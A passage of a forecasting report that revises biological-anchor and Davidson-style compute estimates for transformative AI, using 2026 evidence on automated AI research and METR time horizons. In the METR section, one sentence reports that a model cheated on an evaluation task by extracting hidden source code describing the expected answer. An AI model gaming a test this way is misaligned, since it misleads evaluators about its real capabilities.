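| 1e30 | Central estimate for Grok 4 | 14% | 1e36 |
| 5e31 | High estimate for Grok 4 | 25% | 6e36 |

Even the cut-off at 1e30 raises the median by only one order of magnitude. That delays the median date by about 11 months at Crox's growth rate for effective compute, and by two and a half years at Davidson's original rate.

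Dropping the lifetime anchor altogether has an even smaller effect. The other weights rise slightly, and the median moves to about 2e35. This is also a worse way to use the evidence, because it discards the upper part of the lifetime anchor, which nobody has tested, and keeps the lowest part of the short-horizon anchor, which developers have passed. With a cut-off at 1e30, the short-horizon anchor loses about 7 percentage points and the lifetime anchor fewer than 4, although most discussion of this evidence is about the lifetime anchor.

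The right cut-off depends on how long developers have had to work with each amount of compute. Cotra counts an amount as enough if researchers could build a transformative model with it after two to five years of trying. One disappointing run doesn't rule an amount out, since a better training recipe might have worked. By 2026, developers had worked with 1e27 effective FLOP for about three years, but with 1e29 for only about one. Strictly, only the lowest cut-off in the table is justified so far, and it moves the median by a third of an OOM.

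The case for extending the cut-off beyond the largest run is weaker than it was in 2020. Cotra extended hers to 10,000 times AlphaStar's compute, which was reasonable because that run cost only about $1 million. Grok 4 cost about $490 million, and a run 10,000 times larger would cost nearly $5 trillion, so the absence of such a run is no evidence that it would fail.

### Counting what the models can do

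A cut-off can only raise the estimate, because it removes possibilities only from the bottom of the range. It also ignores how good the models are. A model that could barely write a sentence would have the same effect on the estimate as one that works for hours without help, because both count as "not transformative".

Bayes' rule makes use of the rest of the evidence. For each anchor, a forecaster asks how likely the observed abilities would be if that anchor were right. This probability is called the likelihood, and it changes the weights as follows:

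new weight = old weight × likelihood ÷ sum of (old weight × likelihood) over all anchors

The next table applies the cut-off at 1e30 and then the rule. The likelihoods are invented for illustration and assume that models able to reason and write software at about 1e30 effective FLOP would be ten times as likely if the requirement were fairly low as if it were very high.

| Anchor | Cotra's weight | After the cut-off | Invented likelihood | After both steps |
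|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 5% | 1.5% | 50% | 4% |
| Short-horizon network | 20% | 15% | 50% | 39% |
| Genome | 10% | 10% | 20% | 11% |
| Medium-horizon network | 30% | 33% | 20% | 35% |
| Long-horizon network | 15% | 17% | 5% | 5% |
| Evolution | 10% | 12% | 5% | 3% |
| None of these | 10% | 12% | 5% | 3% |
| Median requirement | 1e35 | 1e36 | | 6e33 |

For the short-horizon anchor, 15% times 50% is about 7.4%, which is 39% of the seven-row total of about 18.7%. The median falls by more than two orders of magnitude from its value after the cut-off and ends more than one order of magnitude below where it started.

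A ratio of ten to one is a strong assumption. If the likelihoods were 30% for the two lowest anchors, 25% for the middle ones and 20% for the rest, the median would be about 3e35, still higher than Cotra's. The two effects roughly cancel when the abilities are twice as likely under the lowest anchors as under the highest, so a forecaster should lower the requirement if they think the ratio is above two and raise it if they think the ratio is below two.

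### Would the high anchors have predicted these models?

The anchors don't determine the ratio, because each one estimates only the compute needed to train a transformative model and doesn't describe what a model trained on a millionth of that compute could do. Forecasters have to make their own assumptions about that.

The size of current models is evidence for a high ratio. Meta's Llama 3.1-405B has about 4e11 parameters, roughly 700 times fewer than Cotra expected a transformative network to have. Karnofsky wrote in 2021 that a model the size of a human brain might soon learn anything a person can do with about one second of thought. Far smaller models now solve problems that take people much longer, though this is partly because they write long chains of reasoning at run time. This would be surprising if ability depended on matching the brain's size and training on very long examples.

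Current models also resemble what Cotra described as the most plausible way for the lifetime anchor to be right. She thought it would require a network that performs 1e11 to 1e12 FLOP per subjective second, has a similar number of parameters, and is trained on examples lasting 1 to 10 seconds. She considered a network that small quite unlikely to be transformative, and examples that short somewhat unlikely to be enough. Llama 3.1-405B performs around 3e12 FLOP per subjective second, and its developers trained it mainly to predict the next token, a horizon of about one second. Llama is not transformative, so the resemblance supports the lifetime anchor only if models of that kind keep improving until they are.

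The best argument for a low ratio also comes from Cotra's report. She expected models trained on short examples to do a lot of useful work, including routine programming, finding errors in code, summarising papers and personal assistance. She had seen early code-completion tools in 2020 and expected them to improve if developers rewarded models for code that ran and passed tests, which is close to what developers later did. She gave substantial weight to long horizons because of a different ability, learning unfamiliar skills over months as efficiently as a person does. If transformative AI depends on that ability, models that program well at 1e30 FLOP are almost as likely under the long-horizon anchor as under the short-horizon one.

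The direction of the update therefore depends on whether the missing abilities grow out of the ones models already have. If skill on short tasks gradually extends to longer and less familiar ones, each improvement is evidence that the requirement is near, and the likelihood ratio is high. If learning on the job needs its own long and expensive training, progress in programming is little evidence of the remaining distance, and the cut-off matters more. Cotra was undecided between these views in 2020. Her 2022 argument that automating AI research would be enough made the question less important.

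### Giving the lifetime anchor more weight

Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster at AI Futures, came to think that the lifetime anchor was more likely than he had previously thought, and that Cotra's cut-off had reduced its probability too much. In the worked example, even likelihoods that favour the lifetime anchor ten to one over the highest anchors leave its probability falling from 5% to 4%, because the cut-off has already removed most of it. Without the cut-off, the same likelihoods raise it to 11% and lower the median to about 2e32.

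Kokotajlo's position is consistent if developers have had enough compute for some time and lack only the right way to use it. Cotra's two main arguments against the anchor were that somebody would already have built the model and that machine learning needs far more examples than people do. One commenter thought both had weakened by the time of PaLM, because models had begun to learn tasks from a handful of examples and a different training method might have produced much more from the same data and compute. Later improvements in training models to reason support the point about training methods, since they raised ability without a matching increase in training compute. They also mean that failing to build transformative AI with a given number of operations is weaker evidence that the number is too small than the cut-off implies.

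Another reader objected that 5% was too low for the lifetime anchor even before any new evidence. If evolution's 1e41 FLOP is a loose upper limit, and 85% of the probability is spread evenly over the 17 OOMs between 1e24 and 1e41, each OOM gets 5%, and the five or so around the lifetime anchor get about 25%.

The even spread seems a more neutral starting point, but the cut-off moves it much further. Its median is 1e34. If a forecaster removes everything up to 1e30, the median rises to 1e37, a shift of three OOMs and three times the shift in the worked example. The more probability a forecaster had put on a low requirement, the more they lost when developers passed those amounts without building transformative AI. People who give the lifetime anchor a high weight must therefore either reject the cut-off or rely heavily on what current models can do.

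### Do the extreme anchors cancel out?

In 2026 Scott Alexander argued in Astral Codex Ten that disputes over individual anchors matter little. The highest and lowest anchors cancel, so keeping only the brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days barely changes the forecast. He is right about the 2020 report, where that anchor's median is 3e34 FLOP and the whole mixture's is 1e35, half an order of magnitude higher.

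This is because Cotra's weights happen to balance, with 35% below the medium-horizon network and 35% above it. New evidence upsets that balance. After the cut-off, about 26% lies below and 41% above, and after the invented likelihoods, 54% lies below and 11% above. The averaging therefore describes her original weights and gives no reason to expect the median to stay where it started.

The medians of the short-horizon and long-horizon anchors are seven OOMs apart, a gap that would take more than six years to close at Crox's growth rate and more than 17 at Davidson's, though Alexander also thinks the differences between horizons are small beside the roughly twelve OOMs between GPT-3 and the requirement.

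His reason for ruling out the short-horizon anchor is also doubtful. He argues that an estimate based on seconds must be wrong because METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, has found that models can complete tasks that take people hours. But METR measures the length of the tasks a finished model can do, while Cotra's horizon is the length of one training example. If a model trained mostly on short examples could do hour-long tasks, that would support the short-horizon anchor. The evidence would count against the anchor only if the model needed long training examples to do long tasks, and developers now provide some of these through reinforcement learning on long tasks.

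### The upper end and the revised evolution anchor

Karnofsky finds the anchors useful mainly as bounds, so how they are weighted matters less to him. On his blog, Cold Takes, he argues from few assumptions that developers will probably train models comparable in size to the human brain within a decade or so. He also argues that training runs as large as the long-horizon and evolution anchors will probably become affordable this century if compute and efficiency keep growing at the rates Cotra estimated.

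With this approach, passing the lifetime anchor means that compute has reached the lower bound, but it doesn't show where in the range the requirement lies. Compute is also closer to the upper bound of 1e41. From 1e30 effective FLOP in 2025, it would take ten years to get there at Crox's growth rate of 1.1 OOMs a year, or until the early 2050s at Davidson's 0.4. The faster pace is unlikely to last ten years, since Crox expects growth in physical compute to slow after about 2030.

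The upper bound is only as reliable as the evolution anchor, which Cotra said she had studied least. In *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* (2023), Ahuja and Schmidt started from the total energy that the Earth received from the Sun and converted it into FLOP, instead of counting the animals alive at each time and guessing how much their nervous systems computed.

The result depends on the assumed rate of converting energy into computation. Ege Erdil had earlier applied this method using the Landauer limit, the least energy that physics allows for a computation, and got about 1e45 FLOP. No animal comes close to that efficiency. Ahuja and Schmidt instead used the efficiency of the human brain, which gives 6e40 FLOP, and of the whole human body, which gives about 2e40. They treat both as upper limits because the average organism turns energy into computation less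 efficiently than a person does. They prefer 2e40, a fifth of Cotra's 1e41.

Ahuja and Schmidt published the work as an unfinished draft, so the exact figure deserves little confidence. Still, two methods that share almost no inputs, one based on worms and the other on sunlight, agree to within a factor of six, which is reassuring.

They also collected other criticisms, some of which imply much larger changes:

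- Evolution needed an environment as well as brains. Nuño Sempere estimated that simulating one would add somewhere between 5e27 and 4e29 FLOP or more, which is negligible beside 1e41. Simulating every molecule on Earth would take about 1e60.
- Evolution may have been lucky. People can only find themselves on a planet where intelligence did evolve, so the typical cost could be up to six OOMs higher.
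- Evolution is an inefficient way to search. For this reason Marius Hobbhahn reduced the anchor's weight to 3%.

Ahuja and Schmidt spent about 15 hours looking for the simplest environment that could produce intelligence, then gave up. They concluded that the answer would rest on speculation about what evolution might have needed, when the anchor was meant to use what evolution did.

In the simplified distribution, lowering the evolution anchor to 2e40 reduces the median requirement by about 5%, and raising it to 1e60 increases the median by less than 10%. Almost all of this anchor's probability lies above the median either way, so its position has little effect on the median. Its weight matters more, since cutting it from 10% to 3% and sharing the difference among the other possibilities lowers the median to about 4e34.

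The position of the evolution anchor matters if it is used as a bound. At Crox's growth rate, moving it from 1e41 to 2e40 brings the latest plausible date forward by about eight months, while a six-OOM allowance for luck pushes it back by more than five years. Karnofsky considers even the original evolution estimate very conservative, because machine learning can improve much faster than natural selection did.

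## What does the share of work already automated imply?

Davidson guessed the compute needed for full automation and worked down from it to the compute needed to automate smaller shares of work. In a 2025 update, Crox instead estimated the share of AI research that existing systems could automate, placed those systems on the effective-compute scale, and added the rest of Davidson's gap to full automation. This gave a threshold of about 2e32 FLOP for full automation, compared with Davidson's 1e36. The same calculation for 2026 gives roughly 4e32 to 2e34 FLOP if AI can now automate 10% to 20% of AI research. The result depends on the estimated share, which is uncertain, and on the gap, which nobody has measured.

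### Crox's calculation

Crox judged that companies could use the models of late 2024, such as o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to automate between 1% and 10% of the tasks in AI research and development (R&D). His central figure was 2.5%, which he acknowledged was hard to ground in data. His main evidence was RE-Bench, a set of research-engineering tasks from METR. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and an early version of o1 matched human researchers who had about four hours, at roughly a tenth of the cost, but people improved much more than the models when both had longer. As a check, Crox reasoned that if AI could do 1% of the work of someone who earns about $500,000 a year, its help would be worth roughly $500 a month, and he suspected that researchers would pay more than that.

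To place these models on the scale, he took the training compute of Meta's Llama 3.1-405B and multiplied it by three for each year since 2022 to account for better algorithms, which gave about 5e26 effective FLOP. OpenAI has not published the size of o1, so he inferred it from the price OpenAI charges and estimated about 1e27 effective FLOP.

The last step adds what remains of Davidson's gap, which is two OOMs from 1% of tasks to 20% and four more to all of them. On a logarithmic scale, 2.5% is about three-tenths of the way from 1% to 20%. About 1.4 of the first two OOMs therefore remain, which makes 5.4 in total:

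1e27 × 10^5.4 ≈ 2.5e32 FLOP

Crox gives the result as about 2e32. He also worked through a conservative and an aggressive case.

| Case | Share automatable in late 2024 | Gap from 1% to 100% | OOMs left | Threshold (2022 algorithms) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | 10% | 4.5 OOMs | 3.3 | about 2e30 |
| Central | 2.5% | 6 OOMs | 5.4 | about 2e32 |
| Conservative | 1% | 8 OOMs | 8 | about 1e35 |

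Crox gives the central and conservative thresholds. The aggressive threshold follows from his inputs if both parts of the gap shrink in proportion. Raising the share from 1% to 10% lowers the threshold by only about 1.5 OOMs, so the change in the gap accounts for most of the almost five OOMs between the conservative and aggressive thresholds.

### The same calculation for 2026

We converted an assumed 2026 run of 5e26 physical FLOP to 2022 algorithms in three ways, and the table adds the remaining gap to each result.

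| Share of AI research automatable | OOMs left | From 1.5e27 (Cotra's rate) | From 4e28 (3-fold a year) | From 6.5e29 (6-fold a year) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 5.4 | 4e32 | 1e34 | 1.6e35 |
| 10% | 4.5 | 4e31 | 1e33 | 2e34 |
| 20% | 4 | 1.5e31 | 4e32 | 6.5e33 |

A faster assumed rate of algorithmic progress raises the compute requirement here, although it usually makes a forecast more optimistic. The observed abilities of today's models are the same whatever rate a forecaster assumes. If algorithms have improved faster, today's models are equivalent to larger training runs with 2022 algorithms, so a developer in 2022 would have needed more compute to match them, and still more for full automation.

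At a 20% share, full automation takes 10,000 times today's effective compute, or 5e30 physical FLOP with 2026 algorithms, whichever column is right. With physical compute growing fourfold a year, developers would achieve that increase in about 3.7 years at threefold annual algorithmic progress, or 2.9 years if the sixfold rate continued. A forecaster who combines a threshold from the third column with a growth rate from the fifth would get a date that is too early.

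The 2026 figures agree fairly well with Crox's central case. His curve puts 20% automation at about 2.5e28 FLOP, just below the 4e28 estimate for a 2026 run. This is a weak test, because the size of the 2026 run is an assumption and every threshold in the table scales with it.

The estimates also depend on the shape of the curve between the known points. The table spaces shares evenly on a logarithmic scale, as the 5.4 OOMs in Crox's central case imply. Davidson's own rule puts the 10% mark nearly five OOMs below full automation instead of 4.5, which would raise the 1e33 in the middle of the table to about 3e33.

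### How much AI research does AI lead?

The most detailed figures come from Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, which the company described in September 2026 in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. Anthropic divided the work of building its models into 378 kinds of task, from designing experiments to repairing a broken training run, and rated how much of each its Claude models did every month. The ratings use a scale from Epoch AI that runs from 0, where AI plays no part, to 5, where it works with no human involved. At level 3, AI collaborates and can do large parts of a task under close direction. At level 4, AI "leads", doing most of the task from a high-level request while a person supervises.

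Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude led 26% of the work in August 2026 and that AI collaborated on or led more than 90%. None of the work reached level 5. The share that Claude led was below 1% in February. Globaia, which redrew Anthropic's charts, puts it at 1% in March, 3% in April, 12% in May, 14% in June, 22% in July and 26% in August.

Anthropic had Claude rate the tasks from Slack messages and other internal records. When staff rated the same tasks, they chose the same level as Claude 59% of the time and were within one level 97% of the time. Two staff members agreed exactly on only 35% of tasks, so the automated ratings look no worse than human ones. But collaborating and leading are only one level apart, and at least 64% of the work is at level 3, so a slight bias in the ratings could change the 26% a great deal.

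Davidson's share covers everything AI could readily do, whereas Anthropic's index measures what Claude did that month, so 26% is too low as an estimate of Davidson's share. But 26% also overstates the labour Claude replaces when it leads, because someone still has to write the request and approve the result. If that takes a quarter of the time the task used to take, the work Claude leads replaces about 20% of the original labour. The much larger amount of work on which Claude collaborates would add to this, but Anthropic has not published how much time that saves.

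Anthropic's mix of tasks has probably changed as well. Davidson's weights stay fixed at their 2020 values, but the automated share calculated from current records can rise even if AI can't do any new tasks, because researchers launch many more experiments when AI makes them easy to launch.

Epoch AI's ratings of 62 tasks done by researchers and engineers at leading companies give a clearer idea of which work remains to be automated. According to Globaia, Epoch AI judged that AI already leads in writing and reviewing code, generating training data and launching training runs. People still choose what to work on, decide what to release and divide up the compute, and AI only helps them think. Epoch AI called these ratings best guesses and warned that a list of tasks is not enough to forecast automation.

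### Code and speed

The figure that the press quotes most often is that Claude wrote over 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its products and systems in May 2026. It comes from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. Writing code is only part of research, so the share of research this represents depends on how researchers used to spend their time. If they spent half of it writing code, handing over 80% of that would automate 40% of their work. Their speed would then rise by at most:

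speed-up = 1 ÷ (1 − share automated) = 1 ÷ 0.6 ≈ 1.7

The formula assumes that the remaining work takes as long as before, but it may take longer because people have to check what AI writes. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review has become the main constraint at Anthropic.

AI also makes it easy to write code of little value. For this reason Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on AI safety, guessed in 2025 that engineers would be less than twice as productive even if AI wrote 90% of their code. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, similarly argued that the roughly eightfold rise in Anthropic's code output might imply only a small gain in research. Others at METR disagreed. A reader of Kwa's post pointed out that if the work other than coding took half the time and could not be sped up, output could at most double. An eightfold rise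 therefore means either that the other work has become faster too, or that much of the new code is code nobody would have bothered to write before. We can't tell which from the share of code written by AI, and the two have very different implications for the threshold.

Measuring research speed directly avoids this problem. Between August and October 2026, METR examined internal data at Anthropic, including the scores of unreleased models, and interviewed staff. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by a speedup of 1.3 or 3 times. METR's best guess was that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration, and it ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause. AI still could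 not, on its own, make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training.

The main quantitative evidence for the doubling is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks. Anthropic's models gained about 15 points a year before October 2025 and about 29 a year afterwards, 1.9 times as fast (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Including other companies' models lowers this ratio to 1.4. Benchmarks consist of well-specified tasks, and progress on less clearly defined work may be slower.

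AI Futures converted METR's findings into a speed-up of about 1.7 from AI alone. By the formula above, that corresponds to automating about 41% of the work, close to the 40% from the coding example. The match is only limited support for either figure, because the coding example assumes that coding takes half of researchers' time. The 1.7 speed-up also covers the whole research process, which depends on compute for experiments as well as labour. If experiments limit progress, researchers' own work must have sped up by more than 1.7 times, and the automated share would be higher. If researchers can instead do much more of the tasks that AI speeds up, a smaller share would produce the same overall speed-up.

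Other readings of the same data give a lower share. According to Globaia, writers at the publication Scheme suggested that the jump might reflect a single larger training run, with a true speed-up of only 1.2 to 1.5 times. Under the formula, that implies a share of 17% to 33%. METR was confident that compute scaling had not accelerated, which counts against this explanation, but outsiders cannot check METR's reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the redactions, saying the details are commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

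Staff estimates are much less useful. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that employees who used the best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average, twice what they had reported a few months earlier for a previous model. By the formula, this would mean that 92% of the work is automated, which cannot be reconciled with a doubling in the pace of progress unless something other than labour limits research very tightly. METR (2026) had already criticised a staff survey in an earlier Anthropic risk report for its small sample, framing and coarse questions, and noted that people find it hard to answer such questions accurately.

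Comparable figures for other companies are scarce. OpenAI says it is making strong progress towards an AI researcher by March 2028, but this goal does not give the share of its work already automated, which the calculation needs. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, found that existing evidence was not enough to measure or forecast the automation of AI research, and that almost all of this evidence depended on what companies chose to release.

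The evidence therefore supports a share between 10% and 40% in the second half of 2026, and most of it favours the upper half of that range. At 40%, Davidson's rule leaves about 2.9 orders of magnitude to full automation. Starting from 4e28, that gives a threshold of about 3e31, about 40 times lower than the threshold for a 10% share.

This calculation combines Anthropic's figure for the share of work automated with an estimate of 5e26 FLOP for xAI's Grok 4 training run. Anthropic has not published the training compute of its models. If its best model used only 1.5e26 FLOP, Epoch AI's speculative figure for the older Claude Opus 4, every threshold would fall to about a third of its value.

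### Research tasks and all other tasks

Crox used a share of AI research as a point on a curve that describes the whole economy, but Davidson expected AI research to be automated first. His report, *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, gave about a 50% chance that AI would go from being able to do 20% of all cognitive tasks to all of them in under three years, and about a 30% chance that it would go from 20% to 100% of AI research in that time. The period for AI research is longer because it starts earlier, when progress is slower.

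Davidson's model can roughly correct for this. It sets the point at which investors "wake up" to AI at 20% of AI research tasks and 6% of all economic tasks. If these two milestones arrive together, AI that can do 20% of research tasks belongs at the 6% mark on the economy-wide curve, about 5.3 OOMs below full automation. Adding 5.3 OOMs to 4e28 FLOP gives a threshold of about 8e33 FLOP, 20 times the 4e32 in the table.

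Whether to make this correction depends on the target. On Cotra's 2022 view that automating AI research would be enough, the figures in the table need no adjustment. Crox's version of the model partly supports her view: once AI can do all AI research, effective compute rises by six or seven OOMs within a year, far more than the missing 1.3. But this jump depends on the model's assumptions about how fast automated researchers can improve algorithms, and someone who doubts those assumptions should use the higher threshold for full automation. Evidence from other paid work would test that threshold more directly.

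### How far the gap can be trusted

The gap affects the answer more than the share does. If 20% of tasks are automated at 4e28 FLOP, a gap of one OOM puts the threshold at 4e29 FLOP, and a gap of eight OOMs puts it at 4e36, above Davidson's original figure. Davidson considered both gaps possible.

Crox also kept Davidson's gap unchanged after lowering his threshold by nearly four OOMs, although Davidson's gap narrows as the threshold falls. A gap of about three OOMs would be more consistent with a threshold near 1e32. It would make Crox's central estimate about 1e31 and the 2026 estimate for a 20% share 4e31. By Davidson's reasoning, then, Crox did not lower the threshold enough.

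Anthropic's monthly figures, taken literally, support the same conclusion. The share of work that Claude led rose from 1% to more than 20% in five months. At Crox's growth rate, effective compute rises by about half an OOM in that time, or perhaps by one OOM if progress is now twice as fast. Davidson expected this step to take two OOMs. If Davidson's estimate for the rest of the gap were too large by the same factor, only one or two OOMs would separate 20% from full automation, and the threshold would be between 4e29 and 4e30.

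There are good reasons to doubt this extrapolation. Many tasks may have been close to moving from "collaborates" to "leads" in the spring and then done so together, much as Davidson expected if jobs share most of their skills. Staff also had to learn to delegate, and Davidson's definition allows a year for such adjustments, so some of the work that Claude led in August would already have counted in March. The first tasks to move were also mostly coding and running experiments. Choosing what to work on remains at the bottom of Epoch AI's scale, and the rapid rise at Anthropic provides no evidence about how much compute it would take to automate that choice.

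Matching the gap to the lower threshold reduces the 2026 estimate tenfold, while applying the gap to the whole economy raises it twentyfold. A threshold between 1e31 and 1e33 FLOP with 2022 algorithms seems most reasonable for AI research alone, and one nearer 1e34 for all cognitive work. Both are well below Davidson's 1e36, but a gap of seven or eight orders of magnitude would bring the estimate back to that figure, and a high share of work automated in 2026 cannot rule out a gap that large.

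*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* sets the effective compute required by extrapolating METR's measurements of how long a task AI can complete, so it doesn't need to guess the share of work automated. Its forecasters consider this better evidence than comparisons with the brain.

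## What does the length of tasks AI can complete imply?

If the trend in METR's measurements holds, AI that can do software tasks lasting a working month needs one to two orders of magnitude more effective compute than the best models of mid-2026, and AI that can do tasks lasting a working year needs two to five. Assuming a 2026 training run of 5e26 FLOP, the requirement is between 6e29 and 2e33 FLOP with 2022 algorithms, far below Davidson's 1e36. This method doesn't rely on guesses about brains, but it does require guessing how long a task an AI must be able to complete before it can replace a company's programmers.

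### How METR measures a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the time horizon, the length of task that a model completes with a 50% success rate. METR measures length by timing skilled people on a set of tasks, then tests the model on the same tasks. Most of the tasks involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, and a program can check the results.

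The people are professionals with about five years of experience on average. METR gives them the same instructions and tools as the AI, asks them to work as fast as they can, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. Each model then makes six attempts at every task, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The last step, as Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains, is to fit a logistic curve that relates success to the logarithm of human time. This amounts to:

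chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^b)

Here t is the time a person takes, h is the 50% horizon, and b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is the value of t at which the curve gives an 80% success rate, which is h/4 if b is 1.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people. Agents usually finish them several times faster, partly because they often write code in one go. A two-hour horizon also doesn't mean a model reliably does half of all two-hour tasks. When METR tested GPT-5 on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, close to its horizon, the model always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

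### The series so far

The values below come from *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026), except the one for Claude Opus 4.5, which comes from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026).

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | About 5 hours |
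| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours (95% interval 5 to 66) |

The length of tasks AI can complete doubled 7.5 times in the 35 months from GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.6, or once every 4.7 months. METR originally found a doubling time of about seven months since 2019. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, estimated about 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. In January, METR (2026) re-estimated 14 models on a larger set of tasks and found a doubling time of 89 days since 2024. Cotra, who now works at METR, guessed that month that the longest task horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of 2026. Claude Opus 4.6 reached half that length within weeks.

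The latest values are the least reliable, because METR has few long tasks and often has to estimate how long people would take on them. In March, METR (2026) corrected a modelling mistake that had inflated recent models' horizons by up to 20%. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. In June, METR (2026) found that its result for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it treated cheating. In one task, the model had extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

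*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some of the new tasks take people far longer than the old ones, and that some abilities are still improving exponentially. The calculations below start from 16 hours, the limit of the older set of tasks.

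### From a horizon to a compute requirement

*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* extends METR's trend to the horizon its forecasters guess an Automated Coder would need, and finds the effective compute at which the trend reaches it. An AI counts as an Automated Coder if an AI company could remove all its programmers, spend 5% of its compute on running the AI, and progress as fast as it would with human programmers and no AI. The forecasters think it reasonable to extend the trend for a few more years because, as a rule of thumb, a trend tends to last about as long again as it already has.

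The choice of horizon rests on much less evidence. Daniel Kokotajlo asks whether a one-month horizon at 80% success is enough or whether "we need 100 years." Starting from 16 hours, it takes 3.4 doublings to reach a working month of about 170 hours, 7 to reach a working year of 2,000 hours, and 13.6 to reach 100 working years.

Turning doublings into compute requires a model of how the two are related. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, assume that the horizon depends only on effective training compute. They also assume that algorithms improve at a rate set by the compute a company spends on experiments, with no separate contribution from researchers. That rules out a runaway in which AI improves software without more chips. If training and experiments each take a fixed share of research compute, then:

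growth of horizon = s × (1 + r) × growth of research compute

s is the percentage by which the horizon rises when training compute rises by 1%, and r measures how strongly extra experiments improve algorithms. OpenAI's research compute and its models' horizons both grew at a roughly constant rate between 2018 and 2025, so Whitfill and colleagues infer that s is constant too. If compute growth halves, horizon growth also halves. In a version that includes human researchers, it falls by about 45%.

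Whitfill and colleagues tested whether s is constant by comparing models of different sizes within Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 families, since models in a family share the same algorithms. A single slope fitted both families fairly well across about four orders of magnitude of compute (R² of 0.906, or 0.949 after a correction for how Meta divided compute between size and data). However, Whitfill and colleagues estimated the Qwen horizons from other benchmarks, the Llama measurements were less careful than METR's usual ones, and the gains levelled off somewhat for the largest models. The researchers don't consider the test decisive.

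Their estimate of s is about 0.454, so doubling the horizon takes 2^(1 ÷ 0.454), or 4.6, times as much effective compute (0.66 orders of magnitude). The doubling time gives a second estimate of the compute needed per doubling. If effective compute grows 10.7-fold a year, it rises by 0.34 orders of magnitude over a four-month doubling time and 0.60 over a seven-month one. The table starts from 4e28 FLOP, which is the compute of the assumed 2026 training run converted to 2022 algorithms, assuming algorithmic efficiency improves 3-fold a year.

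| Basis | OOMs per doubling | Working month | Working year | 100 working years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling every 4 months | 0.34 | 1.2 OOMs (6e29) | 2.4 OOMs (1e31) | 4.7 OOMs (2e33) |
| Doubling every 7 months | 0.60 | 2.0 OOMs (4e30) | 4.2 OOMs (6e32) | 8.2 OOMs (6e36) |
| Slope from Whitfill and colleagues | 0.66 | 2.3 OOMs (7e30) | 4.6 OOMs (2e33) | 9.0 OOMs (4e37) |

The slope measured within families agrees with the seven-month trend, which suggests that the estimate in the four-month row is too low. If each doubling takes 0.66 orders of magnitude of effective compute, three doublings a year mean that effective compute is growing about 100-fold a year instead of 10.7-fold. Physical compute grows only about fourfold a year, so better training methods and longer reasoning would have to supply the rest of the growth. Tasks that take a person a working year would still be 4.6 orders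 of magnitude away, but developers would get there faster. A shorter doubling time therefore lowers the compute requirement only if effective compute has kept growing at its old rate.

### Comparison with Davidson's threshold

Davidson's 1e36 FLOP is 7.4 orders of magnitude above the starting point. This corresponds to a horizon of about 41 working years on the seven-month trend, about 18 with the slope from Whitfill and colleagues, and roughly 25,000 at the four-month rate. The four-month rate and Davidson's threshold together imply that AI could finish projects that would take a person many lifetimes and still be unable to do all cognitive work.

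An Automated Coder takes less compute than full automation, so a lower estimate for it doesn't contradict Davidson. If writing code is half of AI research, an Automated Coder would automate half of the research tasks. Davidson's rule puts that point about 2.3 orders of magnitude below full automation. Raising the table's figures by 2.3 orders of magnitude gives about 1e32 to 1e33 FLOP for full automation if the coder needs a one-month horizon, and 2e33 to 3e35 FLOP if it needs a one-year horizon.

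The AI Futures forecasters prefer a curve that bends upwards, with each doubling of the horizon taking fewer orders of magnitude of compute than the one before. They argue that AI will eventually outperform people at tasks of every length, so the horizon must become infinite at some finite amount of compute. Suppose each doubling takes 10% fewer orders of magnitude than the last. If the next doubling takes 0.34 orders of magnitude, the horizon becomes infinite after 3.4, at about 1e32 FLOP. If it takes 0.60, the horizon becomes infinite after 6, at about 4e34 FLOP. Both are below Davidson's threshold, so the shape of the curve matters as much as the required horizon. Kokotajlo reports that switching to a plain exponential makes his forecast for the Automated Coder five years later.

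### Is this the same horizon as Cotra's?

Scott Alexander's case against the short-horizon anchor treats METR's time horizon as if it were Cotra's effective horizon length, but the two can differ greatly. OpenAI trained GPT-4 mostly on examples with a horizon of about one second, yet its METR time horizon was four minutes, 240 times longer. METR also measures tasks by how long they take people, so an agent that writes in one go what a person writes in stages may complete a 16-hour task in far fewer steps.

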